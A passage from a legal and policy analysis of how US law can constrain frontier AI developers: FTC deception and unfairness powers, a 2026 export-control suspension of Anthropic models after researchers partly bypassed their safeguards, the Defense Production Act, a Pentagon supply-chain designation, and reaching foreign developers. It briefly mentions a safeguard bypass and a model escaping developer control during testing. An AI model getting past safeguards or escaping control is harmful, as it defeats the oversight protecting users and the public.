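Section 5's ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has made no promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has used this power against companies that protected customers' data poorly, and it would suit a case in which Birch's agents leaked customers' files. It is much less suited to catastrophic risk, because most victims of a pandemic would never have bought anything from Birch, and a court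 might not accept that a disaster with a 1% chance is "likely".

A company can also word its promises so that a breach is very hard to prove. Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency page that it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. This may honestly describe unfinished work, but a regulator would struggle to prove that Anthropic wasn't working towards them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics rules, partly because the court considered such rules aspirational.

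Frequent revision also makes a case harder to prove. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revising a policy this often is not improper in a field that changes so fast, but the FTC would have to establish which version a customer had seen and whether it was still in force at the time of the breach.

The risk of liability gives companies a reason to promise less. WilmerHale urges caution about voluntary commitments and tells clients to check them against state and local law and to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general. A cautious lawyer at Alder might replace "Independent testers approve our weapons filter before every release" with "We work with outside experts on safety." Customers would learn less, and the FTC would have almost nothing to enforce. The state frontier laws limit this problem because they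 require large developers to publish a framework, and the FTC can check what a developer tells customers against it.

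## Halting a model under national security powers

Deception cases take months and pose little risk to a company that has made no promises. National security powers work faster and don't depend on what a company has said. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, the licensing rules on sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreign nationals, to two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

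### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, only three days earlier. They shared an underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who got completely past Fable's safeguards would therefore have had capabilities that Anthropic did not offer to the public.

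Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

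Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether it gave a reason. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg, in a story News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both could be right if he named the legal risk but not the evidence for it. That would fit Anthropic's account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), where the company complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only orally. Some reports linked the order to a Chinese group, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this motive comes from anonymous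 sources.

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the reported technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that nobody had found a general way to bypass Fable's safeguards despite thousands of hours of testing. Over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. Even if that is true, officials were entitled to change their minds when they saw new evidence. But they never published that evidence, and most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the technique was.

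### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable had been unavailable for 19.

Anthropic had to agree to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for the affected models and future ones, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

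Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced national security capabilities, and offered staff and computing for government tests. Anthropic said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

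Anthropic's cooperation began as a voluntary commitment, but the letter attached a penalty to it, since the department could now take the company's best models off the market again. In that sense, the commitment gained a legal backstop, though only for one company. The letter's terms would make a poor general rule, because almost any serious incident could show that Anthropic had failed to "deal with" a security risk, and the company can't check in advance whether it is doing enough.

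The order may also have influenced companies that didn't receive it. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what his company considered optimal. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models over a weekend, though it might have agreed to the request anyway.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service to Americans

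Export regulations normally list the controlled items, so every company can see whether it needs a licence. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports. The company is bound as soon as it receives the letter, and the department doesn't have to consult the public or ask a judge first.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

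If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, because people can take knowledge home with them. The law firm Steptoe cites this rule, known as "deemed export", as the reason why nationality determined who could use Fable. Applied to a chatbot, the rule means that a Brazilian student in Ohio needs a licence but her American flatmate doesn't.

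Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, received the same letter and had 10 million customers in the United States, 500,000 of them foreign nationals. Alder has their email addresses and card details but doesn't know their citizenship. It could ask everyone for a passport, but that would take weeks to set up. Passports also wouldn't settle every case, because export rules usually treat permanent residents like citizens. If the check wrongly admitted 1% of the foreign nationals, 5,000 people would have unlawful access. The maximum civil penalty is over $300,000 a violation, so if each person counted as one violation, Alder could owe more than $1.5 billion. A deliberate violation can also mean up to 20 years in prison. Given these risks, the obvious choice would be to switch the model off for everyone.

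Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that had already checked every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans in June, though its users would have given up some privacy.

### Was the order lawful?

The most serious legal objection is that customers never received the model. They typed requests and got answers, while the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules when no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which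 suggests they thought it lacked that power.

The regulations also define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick didn't say what that item was. The regulation on military intelligence is about particular countries, but his order also covered Canadians and Germans. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a Canadian online. This is a good practical argument for a wide order, but it doesn't show that the regulation permits one.

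No court appears to have decided these points. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) describes Legion's claim that the order went beyond the 2018 act and other legislation. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. A challenger usually has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

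A company facing prison sentences can't safely ignore a doubtful order while it waits for a judge. So the department could halt a model for weeks even with a weak legal argument.

### What an export letter can't stop

The letter was extremely effective against a product on sale. In the earlier example, Alder's model earned $20 million a day, so losing it for 19 days would cost the company $380 million, compared with a maximum penalty of about $2 million under SB 53. The power also applies as easily to an American company that has signed no safety commitments as to one that has made many.

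But the power depends on foreigners getting access to the model, and many of the worst risks don't require that. An American can misuse a model to make a weapon, and a model can escape its developer's control during a test run only by American employees. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a licence rule might have forced OpenAI only to remove foreign researchers from the project.

Open-weight models are another gap, as they are for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Export rules generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain freely, so a letter that arrived a day after a model's weights were published would have almost nothing left to control. This could give a company worried about losing its market a reason to publish early.

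### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so the president could direct private industry for national defence. The president can make a company put government orders ahead of its other work. He can also demand information about what an industry can produce.

President Biden used the power to demand information in his AI executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. This added a legal duty to the voluntary White House pledge of that July. Critics thought the order stretched a law about factories and supplies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump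 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Even at its strongest, the requirement couldn't have stopped a release. A company that reported alarming results would have complied, and could have put the model on sale the next day. The act's maximum fine for a wilful violation is $10,000, which is tiny for a large developer. Alder earns that much in about nine seconds. A court can also send the person responsible to prison for up to a year.

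In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act for the opposite purpose. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

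He never carried out that threat, so no court has decided whether the act allows it. Giving the Pentagon's orders for an existing product priority over other customers' is an ordinary use of the act, but making a company supply the product on terms it has refused is much more doubtful. If a court allowed that, a president could use the same law to make one developer report its safety tests and another remove a safety restriction.

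### Excluding Anthropic from government work

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

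Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote it after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The Pentagon had dropped its argument that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the military had installed it. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with a company they portrayed as a saboteur, and that days earlier they had considered treating it as essential to national security. She concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by seeking to punish Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had denied it a fair hearing.

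The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would fail when needed. He found it enough that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and let it contest the decision. He also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

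Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly building restrictions into its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the designation under the second law stays in force.

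A military buyer is entitled to reject software that might refuse an order, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without telling contractors to drop Anthropic. Excluding a model from defence work is a weak safety backstop because the model stays on sale to everyone else. The D.C. Circuit's reading may even discourage safety measures. If Alder states in its framework that it will train its model to refuse help with weapons, and the Pentagon wants that help, the training itself could make Alder a supply-chain risk, a problem its careless rival Birch would not have.

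### Flexible powers or a statutory process

| | Export licence letter | Defense Production Act | Supply-chain exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Fast for a single order, slow for a reporting rule | Immediate if the Pentagon finds the need urgent |
| Legal standard | Risk of military intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Needs of national defence | Risk that a supplier will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
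| Warning to the company | None required | None required before an order | Normally required, but the Pentagon can delay it if the need is urgent |
| Appeal | Very limited | Lawsuit, or a defence if prosecuted | D.C. Circuit for the law still in use |
| Effect on a dangerous model | Can take it off the market | Can reveal test results but is a poor tool for stopping a release | Ends its use in defence work |
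| Use for other reasons | Possible, and hard to detect when the evidence is secret | Hegseth threatened to use it against safety restrictions | One judge found retaliation, while an appeals court rejected that claim under a different law |

The government has a strong case for keeping some flexible power. A cyberattack can spread in hours, and officials may know about it from sources they can't reveal. A statute that lists the dangerous abilities of 2026 could miss those of 2028. Judges also hesitate to overrule military decisions during a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active conflict. The June order also led to a stronger filter within three weeks, whether or not the original flaw justified the order.

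Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objects to the lack of a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would stop almost every new release in the industry, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

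The public evidence doesn't show that the June order was another punishment of Anthropic, although it came less than four months after Trump publicly attacked the company. The models had unusual hacking abilities, and the government also asked OpenAI, which wasn't in the same dispute, to limit a launch. But because Lutnick published neither his evidence nor his standard, Anthropic would have struggled to prove retaliation even if it had happened. In the procurement case, Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's motives because she had its memorandum and emails.

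Some improvements don't need Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use a temporary category in its export regulations, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that trigger a licence requirement. Every developer could then check its own model before release, although the rule would still depend on nationality. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would instead be based on the danger the model poses, and would come with a hearing and a time limit.

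The two procurement cases show that a company's protection depends on the exact wording of the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic won under the narrower wording and lost under the broader one, on largely the same facts. Congress could avoid the same result in an AI statute by allowing officials to halt a model only for what it can do or has done, and by stating that a developer's refusal to remove a safeguard is never a ground for an order.

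## Reaching companies based in another state or country

Anthropic obeyed the June export letter within hours because its offices, staff and bank accounts were in the United States. A company in Shenzhen could have ignored a similar letter about its own model. A government can enforce a law against a company based elsewhere only if the law's text covers the company, a court has personal jurisdiction (power over that particular defendant), and the government has some way to collect the judgment.

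### When a federal law applies abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute has no extraterritorial reach, meaning that it does not apply to conduct in other countries, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued it for securities fraud, alleging that its Florida subsidiary had produced false figures. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law covered only shares bought in the United States, regardless of where the deception began.

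In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court set out two steps. A judge first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it doesn't, the judge identifies the statute's focus and asks whether the case is a domestic application of the statute. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Court made the second step stricter by requiring that the relevant conduct happen in the United States. It threw out a jury award of about $96 million to an American maker of remote controls for trademark infringement around the world, because much of the conduct had happened abroad.

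The FRONTIER Act contains no clause applying it to conduct abroad. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, "foreign commerce" normally means trade between the United States and other countries, not trade within China or between China and Japan. Under *Morrison*, a general reference to foreign commerce also doesn't overcome the presumption against applying U.S. law abroad.

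Suppose Larch, an invented developer in Shenzhen, sells an AI app to Americans. Larch operates in foreign commerce, and it must publish a report on each new model it deploys to American customers, because that deployment happens partly in the United States. But if Larch loses control of an unreleased model in its Shenzhen lab, it could argue that the duty to report incidents doesn't apply. The Commerce Department would reply that the bill is meant to prevent catastrophes in America. Under *Abitron*, however, where the conduct happens matters more than where it has effects. An emergency order against Larch's American sales would have a firm legal basis, but an order to stop training in Shenzhen would not.

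Congress could remove most of this doubt by adding one sentence to the FRONTIER Act. In 2006 it extended the FTC's ban on deception to foreign acts likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, so the FTC can already sue Larch for lying to its American customers about safety. Similar wording would make it much easier to apply the Act's incident duty to Larch's lab.

### Whose spending counts

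A foreign developer could also escape the bill's heavier duties because of how it counts money. Only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" count towards the $1 billion spending test for large developers. The revenue test has no such limit. Suppose Larch has earned $2 billion worldwide and spent $3 billion on AI:

| Larch's spending over three years | Amount | Does it count? |
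|---|---|---|
| Salaries in Shenzhen | $900m | Probably not |
| Chinese chips and data centres | $1.4bn | Probably not |
| Chips bought from an American company | $500m | Yes |
| Computing rented in Virginia | $200m | Yes |
| Total that counts | $700m | |

On this reading, Larch isn't a large developer. It wouldn't need a safety framework, an annual audit or a registration, although an American company of the same size probably would.

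Even some American companies could rely on the phrase "in commerce", which the Supreme Court has long read more narrowly than "affecting commerce". In 1974 it held that asphalt sold within California wasn't sold "in commerce" under federal competition laws, although builders used it for interstate highways. A lab in San Francisco could likewise argue that the salaries it pays there don't count.

A judge might reject both arguments, since the test is obviously supposed to measure a developer's size. The sponsors probably added "in interstate or foreign commerce" to show that Congress has the constitutional power to pass the bill. But the definition of a frontier developer already shows that, so they could delete the phrase from the spending test without losing anything.

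### State laws without a border

The state laws avoid this problem because they count worldwide revenue and have no spending test, but California's has a different gap. In the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) page, the definitions of "frontier developer" and "deploy" don't mention California, so the law, read literally, covers a lab in Paris even if no Californian has ever used its model.

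California's courts wouldn't read the statute that literally. They have their own presumption that state laws don't apply outside the state, so a judge would probably require some connection with California. The statute doesn't specify whether having customers, staff or computers there would be enough.

New York's law is clearer because it requires a link to the state, and MultiState points out that this requirement could help New York defend the law in court. The requirement is weak, though, because a single customer in New York might satisfy it.

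### What the Constitution lets a state do

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, discusses how the doctrine might limit state AI laws.

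The leading case on state laws that affect out-of-state businesses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Producers from other states argued that California was interfering with how they ran their farms, and they asked for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere. The Court refused, explaining that the three older cases behind the proposed rule involved states that had favoured their own businesses. The pork producers didn't claim that California had done so.

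The producers also relied on the *Pike* test, which Notice & Comment, a legal blog, calls the Court's main test for state laws that don't discriminate. Such a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why. Some found no substantial burden, while others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Six justices accepted that courts can still use the test.

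*Ross* strongly supports the states' position. Their frontier laws apply to local and outside developers alike, and California's law affects many companies based in California. A developer can publish one framework online for every state, at little cost to a company earning over $500 million a year. Preventing mass deaths is also a more concrete benefit than sparing voters from complicity in animal cruelty, the benefit at issue in *Ross*.

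Opponents reply that AI differs from pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce much more than older industries did. A farmer can raise some pigs in larger pens for California and sell the rest in Texas, but no developer can afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that recent state proposals impose out-of-state costs that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits.

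This objection is much weaker against SB 53 than against a law that prescribed how to train a model, because a company can follow the same published framework everywhere. It would be strong if, for example, California required a model to refuse certain questions and Texas required it to answer them, because a developer might then have to leave one of the states.

Whether a company can stop serving a state also matters. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether online services can reliably tell which state a user is in. An AI company can check billing and IP addresses, so it can refuse most Californian customers if it objects to California's rules. A few would get around the block, but a sensible attorney general wouldn't penalise the company for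 them.

But under SB 53, a company's duties don't necessarily end when it leaves California. If the state tried to penalise a Texas developer with no Californian customers, staff or computers, the developer would have a very good constitutional defence. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that made sellers living in the state pay artists a royalty even on sales made in other states. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) argues that the debate over state AI laws has paid little attention to this problem. A scope clause like New York's would solve most of the problem.

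Some opponents seem to expect little help from the courts as the law stands. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes *Ross* as part of a judicial retreat and argues that Congress and the executive should step in. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that judges instead ask whether a state law undermines what the union needs to function, though no court is bound to adopt that proposal.

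The best chance of a ruling on whether a state AI law can reach companies based elsewhere came from Colorado. In its lawsuit against the state's algorithmic discrimination law, xAI argued that the law applied to any system affecting even one resident, wherever the company had built it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI is based in Palo Alto and had no Colorado offices, as Cahill notes. The U.S. Department of Justice had told its task force on state AI laws to bring this sort of challenge. Yet when it joined the case in April, it relied on equal protection, and its complaint did not mention effects on interstate trade, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado then replaced the law before any court ruled.

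Larch could make an argument that a Texas company could not, which is that the state law burdens foreign trade. Courts are stricter with such laws because the United States needs to speak with one voice abroad. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down a California tax on Japanese shipping containers partly for that reason. Congress could settle the question by expressly allowing states to apply frontier laws to foreign developers, and a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption would be a natural place to do so.

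### Getting a foreign company into court

A company can always be sued in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A court elsewhere can hear the case only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim relates to that business. In October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. OpenAI sells subscriptions all over the country, so it would struggle to argue that it had never sought customers in those states.

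The rules for online sellers are less settled. A company normally can't be sued in a state just because people there can read its website, but it usually can be if it regularly sells to the state's residents and the claim concerns those sales. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian accused a Canadian payments company of putting tracking software on his phone while he shopped. The Ninth Circuit let him sue in California even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. By the same reasoning, California could probably sue Larch over an app that the company knowingly runs on thousands of Californian phones.

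Other courts may require more. In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped a New Jersey worker from suing an English manufacturer in that state after its machine injured his hand. The company had used a distributor to sell to the United States as a whole but had not targeted New Jersey specifically.

Federal law is better suited to reaching foreign companies. If no single state's courts could hear a federal claim against Larch, a federal court can consider Larch's ties to the country as a whole. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less tightly than it limits state courts' power. A state attorney general whose suit against Larch would fail under state law could therefore succeed under the FRONTIER Act.

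The state still has to deliver the lawsuit to Larch. China accepts foreign court papers only through its own government, which can refuse requests it thinks harm China's sovereignty or security. Delivery can take a year or more, and Larch might release several new models in that time.

### Why a fine may go unpaid

If Larch ignores the case, the court can rule against it by default and impose a penalty of, say, $60 million. Courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties, even if they would enforce an order to pay a supplier or compensate a victim. A Chinese court would almost certainly not make Larch pay, so the US government would need to find something Larch owns in the United States to collect from.

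Suppose Larch earns $10 million a month from Americans through app stores, which pay developers about 45 days after each sale. The stores would owe Larch about $15 million at any time. The government could seize that money and later payments, reaching the full $60 million after about four and a half more months of sales. But Larch could stop selling as soon as the seizures began. It would then have lost $15 million and its American business, and the remaining $45 million would probably stay unpaid.

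European regulators have had trouble enforcing their rules against Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and a further €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply. Clearview had no European offices and denied that European law applied to it. In 2025 campaigners were still complaining that it ignored such fines.

A subsidiary in the United States doesn't necessarily help the government collect penalties from a foreign developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order binds a developer's affiliates, but ordinary penalties apply only to the developer. If Larch's sales subsidiary in New York had $40 million in the bank, the government would have to persuade a judge that the subsidiary wasn't really a separate company before it could take the money. Congress could avoid that argument by making affiliates jointly liable for unpaid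 penalties.

Prison may worry Larch's managers more than the fine. The bill would punish a wilful violation of an emergency order with up to ten years in prison. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so managers who stayed in China would be fairly safe, but they would have to be careful about travelling abroad.

Collection can even fail between states. States must normally enforce each other's court judgments, but an old exception covers penalties. In 2011 Nevada's supreme court refused to enforce a California penalty over an illegal billboard. This should rarely matter for frontier developers, because a company large enough to owe a penalty under California's frontier AI law will usually have money or customers in the state.

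### Four companies and three obstacles

Suppose four companies have trained frontier models. Birch, the American holdout, moves its headquarters to Dubai but keeps its American customers. Larch sells its app from Shenzhen. Hazel, a lab in Berlin, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and sells nothing in America. Willow, somewhere in Asia, uses its model only in its own country.

| Company | Do the laws cover it? | Can an American court try it? | Can the government collect? |
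|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Yes for American sales, doubtful for work done in Dubai | Yes, for claims about its American business | Yes, while it keeps assets or income in the United States |
| Larch | Yes for American sales, but probably not as a "large" developer under the federal bill | Yes in federal court and probably in California | Only what it has or earns in the United States |
| Hazel | Probably | Doubtful | No |
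| Willow | No, unless a court reads SB 53 literally | No | No |

How much Birch gains depends on what it moves. If it moves only its headquarters abroad and leaves most of its computers in Texas, its training still happens in the United States. The government could also seize a data centre much more easily than a bank account in Dubai. Moving from California to Texas would achieve even less, because Birch would still have Californian customers.

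If Birch also moves its researchers and computers, the law will have much less control over what happens before release. That is a serious loss, because the attack on Hugging Face started during an internal test. But few companies could move quickly. Birch would have to build new data centres and persuade its best researchers to emigrate, and some of them would join Alder instead. The threat to leave is therefore most credible from a small developer, which has less to move, but the heavier rules may not cover such a company anyway.

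Hazel is hard to reach for different reasons. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying as deployment, and New York's law covers a model that is operating in the state, which might include a copy that a stranger runs on a server there. Under the federal bill, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification" that would require a new report. Hazel could argue that it gives its model away and isn't operating in American commerce, but regularly distributing software to Americans through an American website may be enough to qualify.

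Jurisdiction is a bigger problem, because Hazel offered the same file to the whole world and didn't aim it at any state. Its contract with an American hosting site connects it only weakly to the United States. Even if a court ruled against Hazel, there would be nothing to seize, and an order to withdraw the model wouldn't remove the copies on other people's computers. The government could do more by pressuring the hosting site.

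None of these laws reaches Willow. The federal bill covers only models made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, so Willow's model falls outside it even if Willow trained it on American chips. Willow's agents could still hack an American hospital. Federal hacking law covers attacks from abroad on American computers, but prosecutors could act only after the attack, and they would have to prove intent and arrest someone. To prevent such an attack, the United States would need help from Willow's government or some control over what Willow can buy.

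### Has any foreign developer complied with SB 53?

As of December 2026, no Chinese or European developer appears to have published a framework under SB 53.

That doesn't prove anyone broke the law. Some foreign developers earn too little to count as large, and others may not have trained a model above the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for outsiders to estimate the computation used to train it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens it trained on. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3% of the threshold.

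Newer Chinese models may have used far more computing power than earlier ones, and companies such as Alibaba easily pass the revenue test. But if a developer keeps its training figures secret, California can't tell whether the developer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The state would need to demand the figures, and a company with no office in California could ignore the demand. It would help to require every large company that sells a general-purpose model in California to state whether it has crossed the computing threshold, because a false answer would be easier to punish than silence.

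### Registration and local agents

Registration can make a foreign company easier to find and sue. Large developers must file disclosure statements with New York's AI office, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to give its principal address, its American offices and three contacts. A privately held developer would also have to name anyone who owned 5% or more of it, now or in the previous five years. That could reveal whether a company had moved abroad only on paper and kept the same owners.

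However, the bill doesn't require any of the contacts to live in the United States or to accept court papers. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which many companies would pay to avoid an audit. And if Larch's spending in China doesn't count, it won't have to register at all.

Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, formally the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026), has a more direct rule. A foreign developer would have to name an American agent to receive court papers before offering a covered product in the United States. The agent would have to accept the role in writing, and the developer would have to report any change within 15 days. A developer without an agent couldn't deploy a covered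 product there, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. The public could look up the agents in a register.

This would save the government months of waiting for China to deliver a lawsuit. The wording needs work, because the agent must be a "permanent resident", which in immigration law means a foreigner with a green card. The sponsor can't have intended to exclude American citizens. It is also unclear whether a company that provides agents professionally would qualify.

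Naming an agent makes it easier to deliver a lawsuit but doesn't give a court power over the developer. The draft's registration rules don't treat naming an agent as consent to be sued, though Congress could add that. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a company's registration to do business there as consent to lawsuits in its courts. Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote decided the case, suggested that such a law might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, so a federal rule would be safer than a state one.

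An agent doesn't pay the developer's fines either. Foreign companies that import goods into the United States in their own name already need both a resident agent and a customs bond, under which an American insurer promises to pay what they owe. A frontier law could require the same of foreign developers whose American sales exceed a certain level. If Larch had to post a $60 million bond before selling its app, it couldn't escape the penalty by withdrawing from the market.

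Other governments might respond by demanding bonds from American developers, and European law already requires some of these developers to appoint a local representative. The sales threshold should be high enough to exempt small foreign companies. But an agent and a bond would cost a company like Larch very little compared with its $120 million a year in American sales, and would put it in much the same position as its American competitors. Neither requirement would work on Hazel or Willow, because they have no American sales to lose.

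## Acting on foreign developers through chips, hosting and market access

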